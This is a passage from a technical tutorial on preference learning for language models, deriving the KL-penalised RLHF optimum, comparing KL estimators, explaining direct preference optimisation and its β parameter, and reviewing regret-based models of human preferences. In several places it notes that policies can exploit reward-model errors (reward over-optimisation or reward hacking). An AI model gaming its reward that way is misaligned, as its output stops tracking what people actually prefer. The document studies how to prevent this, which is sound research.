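where E_π is the average over sequences from the policy and c is a constant. Multiplying by c doesn't change which policy is best, so c does the same job as β in the objective that RLHF uses for each prompt x:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this objective to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward model trained on human choices. They subtracted β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each response, which on average subtracts β times the KL divergence. They gave three reasons for this penalty. First, it acts as an entropy bonus. Second, it keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward scores are meaningful. Third, in some tasks the penalty was part of the task itself, because people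 judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target divergence, such as 10 nats for cheerful text, and adjusted β during training to reach it. As in the restaurant problem, the designer chooses the constraint, which determines the multiplier.

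Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the first two reasons and tested the second. They trained policies with a range of values of β and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with a little optimisation but got worse with more, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

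By 2022 the penalty was routine. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, sets β to 0.02 and gives only one reason for the penalty, which is to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including two of reading comprehension. Raising β reduced the reward without fully restoring the lost performance, so a penalty on divergence doesn't protect every ability the reference policy has. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked better.

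### Entropy plus a reward for likely text

Splitting the logarithm, as in the sequential case, turns the penalty into an entropy bonus and a reward for responses that the reference policy finds likely:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + E_π[ β log π_ref(y|x) ].

The second term is essential for language. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 continuations, nearly all gibberish. A plain entropy bonus does not favor the readable continuations over the gibberish.

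The entropy term also matters because it keeps the best policy from always giving the same response. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference policy and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, adding β log π_ref to the rewards gives about −0.69, −0.20 and 0.39, so without entropy the best policy would always give the third response. At any β above about 2.18, it would always give the first. Jaques and colleagues tried using the log-probability reward without an entropy term, and had to add randomness back manually when generating melodies.

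### Proof of the closed-form optimum

With both terms, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ).

Ziegler and colleagues already stated this formula in 2019. To prove it, take the logarithm and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

(Direct preference optimisation, in 2023, began from this line.) Now substitute it into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. Since Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the average:

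J(π) = β log Z(x) + β E_π[ log(π*/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref) ]

= β log Z(x) − β E_π[ log(π/π*) ]

= β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

As in the earlier check of the softmax, only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β log Z(x). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof and states the one condition on the reward, that Z(x) be finite. This holds whenever rewards are bounded above. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

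For the three responses:

| Response | π_ref | r | exp(r) | π_ref × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 2.793, so β log Z is 1.027. As a check, π* has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323 from the reference policy, and the difference is 1.027. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.7. Always giving the third response earns a reward of 2 but has a penalty of log 5, or 1.609. Its score is therefore 0.391, which is worse under this objective than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

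### The reference policy as a prior

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that it should be read that way. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of response 3 against response 1 are 0.4 to 1. The evidence favours response 3 by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds are the product, 2.96 to 1.

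In ordinary Bayesian inference, though, the evidence term is the probability of something observed, and a reward is not a probability. Korbak and colleagues handle this with Levine's yes-or-no variable, setting β = 1. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example leaves none positive, so exp(r) can be the probability of a yes. The three probabilities are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1. A response drawn from the reference policy gets a yes 37.8 per cent of the time, and the responses that get a yes are distributed exactly as π*. Levine's objection to this method, that it is optimistic about luck, doesn't apply here because adding a given token to a text always has the same result. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for any β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", which seems the more careful term.

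The device also suggests a way to sample from π* without training. One draws a response from the reference policy, keeps it with probability exp(r), and otherwise draws again. In the example this takes 2.6 draws on average. Korbak and colleagues emphasize this. They see choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, so reinforcement learning is only one of several methods for the second. On this view, a model can go wrong because the target was bad or because training didn't reach it, and the two failures need different remedies.

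They also argue that the objective itself is flawed without the penalty, because even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. They consider a full distribution useful even in translation, where one might think only the best output matters. It lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and a model's single most likely output is often poor.

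They concede that their account leaves some observations unexplained, including the 2022 finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula can partly explain this. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then π* raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√2 times the square root of the divergence. But this compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues followed policies through training.

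Bayesian updates can be chained, with each posterior serving as the next prior. Developers do something similar when they stop, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. After k rounds with the same reward, the formula gives

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( k r(x,y)/β ),

which is what a single round with β/k would give. Two rounds in the example lead to probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two procedures in experiments. They matched, as predicted, on the reward model's score, but the policies trained with resets did significantly better on the true reward. The formula can't account for that, because it describes only where training ends if it succeeds. The route evidently matters as well.

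### How far training gets

Reinforcement learning often stops well short of π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by reweighting a large sample of responses from the reference policy. After the two million training episodes they used in their main experiments, the trained policy's reward was still significantly below this estimate, though longer training mostly closed the gap.

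InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so a reward gap of 1, at which annotators split about 2.7 to 1, multiplies the preferred response's odds in π* by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. It is very unlikely that 256,000 episodes of training got anywhere near such a policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reached some limit. It cites evidence that, at a given divergence, a penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward.

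### Estimating the penalty

Nobody can add up 10^113 terms, so developers estimate the divergence from the responses that the policy produces during training. Write ρ = π_ref/π for the probability ratio of a sampled response or token. There are two common estimates:

K1 = −log ρ,

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K1 is the quantity whose average defines the KL divergence. K3, from a blog post by John Schulman, adds ρ − 1 to K1, which averages zero under π. Both therefore average to the KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. When π = π* in the example, each averages 0.323, with a standard deviation of 0.77 for K1 and 0.26 for K3. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used K1, and DeepSeek's 2024 model DeepSeekMath used K3.

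The two projects also used the estimate at different points in the calculation. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that GRPO instead adds the estimate directly to the loss, which training minimises by gradient descent.

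That turns out to matter. The policy affects the average of an estimate K in two ways, by determining the value computed for each response and by determining which responses turn up. The gradient accordingly has two terms:

∇E_π[K] = E_π[∇K] + E_π[K ∇log π].

Putting K in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. For K1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. K1 therefore works in the reward but adds only noise in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that K3 in the loss has the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). K3 in the reward therefore has the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) minus KL(π_ref‖π), and the subtracted term rewards the policy for moving away from the reference as measured by KL(π_ref‖π).

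In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used all four combinations to train two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with several values of β. The middle column below gives the divergence whose gradient each combination follows on average, for a single choice.

| Estimate and place | What it penalises | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
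| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |

K1 in the reward gave better models than the other stable combination. At β = 0.05, its advantage for the Qwen model averaged 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the advantage was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science. Both models benefited in both subjects, but two models are too few to say where the benefit is largest.

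K3 in the loss is stable, but it leads to a different policy. Tang and Munos give its optimum as

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / ( λ − r(x,y) ),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, this gives 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566, which is not far from π*. At β = 0.1 the difference is enormous. The worst response keeps a probability of 2.5 per cent, whereas π* gives it about five in a billion. Anyone who reads rewards off such a policy with the standard formula will get the wrong numbers.

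One remedy is to put half the square of log ρ in the loss. Tang and Munos point out that this has the right gradient there, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. They also warn that penalties computed token by token in the loss ignore how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the slightly older policy that generated the response. Differentiating this ratio supplies the missing term.

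### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

The KL penalty is still standard when training on a learned reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes it for the reason given in 2020, that a policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Practice varies more in reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer and there may be no reward model to exploit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. Shah and colleagues also got higher scores with smaller values of β in both stable set-ups.

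Among smaller projects, *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with software tools, sets the coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty only because a second copy of the model did not fit in the memory of two GPUs, so the omission is not evidence that the penalty does harm. By contrast, *iGRPO* (2026) keeps K3 in the loss for mathematics, and *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1.

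Adding a KL penalty to the loss may do little to keep a model close to the reference policy. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, adds K1 to the loss, averaged over the length of the response, and reports that this limits drift and stabilizes training. But the gradient of K1 is ∇log π, which doesn't contain the reference policy. If the code follows the published formula, the term can't pull the model back towards its starting point, and any added stability must come from something else.

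Some developers now use the penalty mainly for stability. Large training runs often learn from responses generated several updates earlier. In such runs, Shah and colleagues found that training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a penalty collapsed when rewards came only at the end of a task, with errors rising as training went on. The penalty in that paper, however, measures divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. This moving reference limits each step but not the total distance, so the final policy need not resemble π_ref exp(r/β)/Z for any fixed starting model.

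## Direct preference optimisation, 2023

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty was in print by 2019, but nobody could evaluate it for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers therefore fitted a reward model and used reinforcement learning to move the policy towards π*. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoided both steps by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Z(x) then cancels, because comparisons depend only on differences between rewards.

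### The derivation

Solving the closed-form optimum for the reward, as in its proof above, gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of the policy, written r̂(x,y). The second depends on the prompt but not on the response.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). Substituting the last equation for each reward gives the difference

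β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) − β log Z(x).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two Z(x) terms are equal and cancel. (They would not cancel if people compared answers to different questions.) What remains is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

This expresses a fact about people entirely through two policies, and everything in it is easy to compute. The probability of a given response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which a language model supplies in one pass. (The derivation itself treats the whole response as a single action; work from 2024 repeats it token by token.)

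The last step is to replace π*, which nobody knows, with a trainable policy π_θ, and to choose its parameters θ by maximum likelihood. For preferred responses y₊ and rejected responses y₋, that means minimising

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x) ) ) ],

where E is the average over the comparisons in the data. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with r̂ in place of r, so the language model acts as its own reward model. Training needs no separate reward network and no sampling from the policy.

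In the example of three responses with β = 1, the implicit rewards of the best policy are as follows.

| Response | π_ref | π* | π*/π_ref | Implicit reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.358 | −1.027 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.973 | −0.027 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 2.645 | 0.973 | 2 |

Each implicit reward is below the true one by the same amount, β log Z = 1.027, so the differences between rewards are correct. Response 3's reward is 2 higher than response 1's, and people should prefer response 3 to response 1 with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

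DPO runs this calculation in the opposite direction. Suppose that many people compare responses 3 and 1, and 88.1 per cent of them choose response 3. If m is the gap between the two implicit rewards, the average loss on this pair is

−0.881 log σ(m) − 0.119 log σ(−m),

which is smallest at m = 2. Comparisons of responses 2 and 1 likewise fix that gap at 1. The two gaps, together with the rule that probabilities add up to one, leave π* as the only possible policy. DPO recovers it from the proportions in which people choose, so the minority votes matter as much as the majority's.

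The substitution also works when people rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats ranking as choosing the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Z(x) cancels from the probability of each choice. In the example, the ranking 3, 2, 1 has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486.

### The gradient and the weight on each pair

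The derivative of −log σ(t) is −σ(−t). In the DPO loss, t is the gap r̂(x,y₊) − r̂(x,y₋), and only π_θ depends on the parameters, since π_ref is fixed. The chain rule gives

∇L = −β E[ σ( r̂(x,y₋) − r̂(x,y₊) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y₊|x) − ∇log π_θ(y₋|x) ) ].

Each training step moves against this gradient, which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The factor σ(r̂(x,y₋) − r̂(x,y₊)) weights each pair by the probability that the current policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, assigns to the rejected response being preferred. Training starts from π_θ = π_ref, where every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the implicit reward ranks correctly by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.88.

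The weights also explain why training stops at π*. When the gap between responses 3 and 1 reaches 2, each vote for response 3 raises the gap with weight 0.119, and each vote for response 1 lowers it with weight 0.881. Since 88.1% of the votes between the two are for response 3 and 11.9% are for response 1, the effects cancel.

The reference policy enters the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, nothing would tie the policy to its starting point, and training could keep lowering the probability of rejected responses indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(y₊|x) and lowers log π_θ(y₋|x). On summarisation, it produced long strings of the word "when".

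The gap can widen even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a theoretical analysis from 2024 in which DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. Part of the reason is that the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability, rather than its log-probability, is inversely proportional to that probability. The derivative is therefore larger in magnitude for the rejected response once it is the less likely of the two.

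Several other methods from the same period also trained on preferences without reinforcement learning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe one called SLiC-HF, whose main loss term is

max( 0, δ − log π_θ(y₊|x) + log π_θ(y₋|x) ).

The SLiC-HF loss has one term that pushes the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses apart until they differ by a fixed margin δ, and another that keeps the model producing good text. The margin doesn't depend on the reference policy or on whether 60 or 95 per cent of people prefer the first response. DPO is about as simple, but its loss is derived from a likelihood, so we can work out which policy minimises it.

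### One implicit reward for every class

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref), which leaves out β log Z(x), loses no generality. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. As shown earlier, equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same best policy, since adding f(x) is reward shaping in a one-step problem.

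They prove that, if β > 0 and π_ref(y|x) > 0 for every prompt and response, each class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. They take any reward r in the class and subtract β log Z(x). The result is still in the class, and by the inverted formula it equals β log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the best policy for r.

There is only one such reward in each class. Suppose there were two, belonging to policies π and π′ and differing by f(x). Then

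π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp( f(x)/β ).

Summing over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero and the two rewards are the same. In the example, rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 7) are equivalent, and both give the implicit rewards in the table. For a single-step problem, the implicit rewards are the soft advantages defined earlier, because V* is β log Z.

The proof also needs Z(x) to be finite, as the closed-form optimum does. In theory, a language model easily meets the condition on π_ref, because it computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. But a probability of 10^−40 is enough for the theorem, and no data set will contain a response that rare. The words "for some policy π" involve a stronger assumption. They allow any assignment of probabilities to responses, whereas a real network can produce only those that some setting of its parameters gives.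 *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) accordingly states the link between reward and policy for a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response, and notes that the implicit rewards of a parameterised policy are only a subset of all rewards.

### A better implicit reward is not always a higher probability

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection. They argue that the derivation silently assumes that π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This fails whenever

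log( π_ref(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₋|x) ) < −( r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) )/β,

that is, when the reference policy's bias towards the worse response is too strong for the reward to overcome. In the three-response example it fails for responses 3 and 1 if β exceeds 2.18. At β = 3, the best policy has probabilities of 0.382, 0.320 and 0.298, so the model gives response 1 most often, although 88 per cent of people prefer response 3 to it.

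Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only when π* never gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one. This is too strong, because DPO's substitution is an identity that holds whichever of π*(y₊|x) and π*(y₋|x) is larger. At β = 3, the implicit rewards of responses 3 and 1 are 1.194 and −0.806, which still differ by 2, so π* still minimises DPO's loss. Yang and colleagues grant that RLHF's own optimum favours the worse response in these cases, and they call it the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence.

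In practice, a low DPO loss still shows only that the model has moved away from the reference in the direction people prefer. It may not have moved far enough to produce the better answer more often than the worse one. Yang and colleagues add a constraint to the objective to rule this out, which changes the target policy.

### What β measures

Most accounts of DPO describe β as the strength of the KL penalty. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, says that β controls how strongly the policy "is anchored to" the reference. β does enter the derivation through that penalty, but the derivation also sets k, the coefficient of rationality from the first section, to 1 by convention. This ties the unit of reward to how consistently annotators choose.

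If k can take other values, the same substitution gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( kβ [ log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ] ).

The coefficient b that a developer sets in the DPO loss is therefore the product kβ. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes it as the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, and points out that comparisons cannot separate the two. Economists and marketing researchers met the same problem earlier. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that the unit of utility in multinomial logit models, which turn utilities into choice probabilities with a softmax, is inversely related to the variance of the error.

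Suppose less consistent annotators, for whom k = 0.5, replace the original ones, while the three responses, their true rewards and b = 1 stay the same. The new annotators prefer response 3 to response 1 only 73.1 per cent of the time, so DPO fits a gap of 1 between the two responses instead of 2. The trained policy becomes (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), and its divergence from the reference falls from 0.323 to 0.084, even though b, which is supposed to control the divergence, has not changed. Measured against the true rewards, the KL weight β = b/k has doubled to 2. Setting b to 0.5 would restore the policy trained on the original annotators' preferences.

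RLHF with a separate reward model has the same ambiguity, since the reward model would learn rewards half as large from the second group of annotators. The ambiguity is easier to overlook in DPO, where β stands for both the KL weight and k. *SP^2DPO* gives each pair its own β according to how reliable the preference is, and describes this as varying the strength of regularisation. The derivation suggests a simpler reading, in which the KL weight is constant and k varies from pair to pair.

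The coefficient has a further effect that has nothing to do with the optimum. It multiplies the gradient, so under plain stochastic gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient, a smaller β also means slower training. Kruzhilov models this by supposing that a pair stops having any influence once its gradient falls below some tolerance τ. If Δ is the gap between the two log-ratios, before multiplying by β, training stops when β σ(−βΔ) = τ, which gives

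Δ = (1/β) log( β/τ − 1 ).

For β below 2τ, training makes almost no progress. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model followed this pattern, with a KL divergence per token of 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 1.00 at β = 0.0025 and 0.07 at β = 0.075. The closed-form optimum moves further from the reference as β falls, so the runs with the smallest β had stopped far short of it.

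This matters less with the optimisers that most developers use, such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient. Kruzhilov estimates that they hide the effect throughout the usual range of β, from 0.01 to 0.2. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found roughly the conventional pattern in an online version of DPO. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, a smoothed measure of divergence rose from 0.06 to 0.89, and the peak rating from the study's "gold" evaluator rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points.

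Comparing runs by their loss can be misleading, because the loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their loss curves nearly coincided, but one model had diverged about three times as far from the reference as the other, and their win rates on a standard test of instruction-following differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant distinguishes such runs without changing the best policy.

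### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and tuned β very little.

In the sentiment task, a version of GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone from their first two to eight tokens. The model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier, in place of human judges, picked the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs. The researchers made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, measuring average reward and KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

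PPO had access to the true reward, so a bad reward model can't explain the result, and PPO must have optimised the objective poorly. That fits the earlier finding by Ziegler and colleagues that reinforcement learning stopped short of the best achievable reward. The experiment is less informative about the derivation. The response that the classifier scored higher was always labelled as preferred, so the labels had none of the noise that Bradley-Terry assumes, and the formula for π* doesn't give the policy that a particular β should produce. Comparing reward at equal divergence avoids relying on that formula.

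For summarisation, the models condensed Reddit posts, a task known as TL;DR. The preferences came from the 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, whose annotators had judged summaries written by a different model. GPT-4 compared each new summary with one written by a person. DPO won 61 per cent of the time and PPO 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Sampling temperature applies only when the finished model generates text, and is separate from α and β. At higher sampling temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to the level of the base model, while DPO's fell much less.

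People also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, and chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47 per cent of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54 per cent when the question also asked for concision. The main results use the second wording because GPT-4's answers then agreed more closely with people's. That choice is reasonable, but rewording the question moved the result by 7 points, more than the 4 points between DPO and PPO in the main comparison.

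Rafailov et al. then tested the same two models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had published, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. No supervised model was available to serve as the reference, so the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the preferred replies. According to GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred ones in the data. The researchers had no working PPO model for comparison, because they couldn't find settings at which a publicly available one outperformed the base model. As a "rough proxy" for PPO, they used the best of 128 sampled replies, as scored by a reward model, and DPO did about as well or better.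 The evidence that DPO matches PPO therefore comes from the sentiment and summarisation tasks.

Later comparisons have been more favourable to PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews two of them. One found PPO superior when carefully tuned. The other found that DPO could match it given high-quality preference data, and that better data improved results by 8 per cent, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5 per cent. The same review puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of DPO, which helps explain why DPO spread so quickly.

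### The assumptions

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum leaves open whether real training finds it. Liu and colleagues point out that standard DPO treats all annotators as having the same preferences, which biases the model towards the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows where this bias enters. It gives each annotator a separate utility function with Gumbel noise, so that Bradley-Terry holds for each person, and then fits a single reward to everyone's pooled choices. Yang and colleagues quantify other gaps with separate error terms for a network that cannot represent the target, for a finite sample (which shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size) and for incomplete optimisation.

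In full, DPO arrives at the policy that is best for people's true reward under these assumptions, most of which researchers have since tested:

1. The Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose.
2. One reward function fits all raters.
3. The policy class is unrestricted, so some setting of the network gives π*.
4. The reference policy gives every response some probability.
5. The data cover the responses that matter, including those the trained policy will produce.
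6. Training reaches the optimum of the loss.

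## Regret as the basis of preference, 2022 to 2025

DPO treats a whole response as one action, so the Bradley-Terry model needs only one reward for each option. A robot takes many actions, and people usually judge it by comparing two short stretches of behaviour, called segments. A model of their choices has to specify which quantity people compare. Until 2022, nearly all research assumed it was the total reward earned during each segment. That year, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, proposed that people compare regret instead. In the maximum-entropy setting, this proposal leads to a loss that contains only the policy.

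### Summed reward or regret

The older model predicts that people prefer segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

σ( Σ₁ r(s,a) − Σ₂ r(s,a) ),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ add up over the steps of each segment. The regret of a single action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the future reward that the agent gives up by taking a instead of acting optimally. This is the negative of the advantage, so the regret model predicts a probability of

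σ( Σ₁ A*(s,a) − Σ₂ A*(s,a) ).

Hejna and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. The agent moves towards the goal in one segment and away from it in the other, but doesn't reach it in either. Both segments earn nothing, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split in preferences. Under the regret model, moving away adds regret if reaching the goal later is worth less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start five moves from the goal, two moves away from it have a total discounted regret of 0.23, and two moves towards it have none.

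The gap is larger if every move has a reward of −1, as in an example from Knox and colleagues. Both segments then have a total reward of −2. But the agent that went the wrong way has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people prefer the other segment.

When actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the values in the middle of a segment cancel, and its regret is

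V*(first state) − [ Σ r(s,a) + V*(last state) ].

Regret therefore depends on where a segment starts and ends as well as on the reward in between. Suppose one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward so far, but the second has the lower regret.

When outcomes are random, regret measures the quality of the decision, not luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high reward but is still a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

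### The delivery study

To find out which model fits people's preferences better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. The participants practised driving the van, and then each gave preferences for 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

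They computed each model's average loss on preferences held out from fitting, using the true rewards and fitting only their scale.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. Answers of "same" lower the last two figures. Regret fits better, but much variation remains unexplained. In a second, more direct test, which compared pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

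The researchers also used the preferences to learn reward functions and computed the best policy for each. With batches of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without those data, that model led to policies worse than random driving.

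The study is small, and its setting is unusually favourable to regret. Participants knew the exact rewards and could see the whole map, so they could often tell a good move from a bad one. However, the best route was hard to work out from most squares, and regret still fitted better.

### What the preferences determine

Knox and colleagues also showed that if people follow the regret model, unlimited preferences from them would determine which policies are optimal. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so a full ranking of segments identifies every optimal action. The preferences don't determine the reward, because shaping leaves regret unchanged.

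Preferences based on summed reward can fail to determine even the optimal policy. If segments have equal lengths, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both sums equally and changes no predicted choice. But in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the constant can change which policy is optimal. For example, the optimal policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible if the reward is −1 per move, but never reaches it if the reward is +1.

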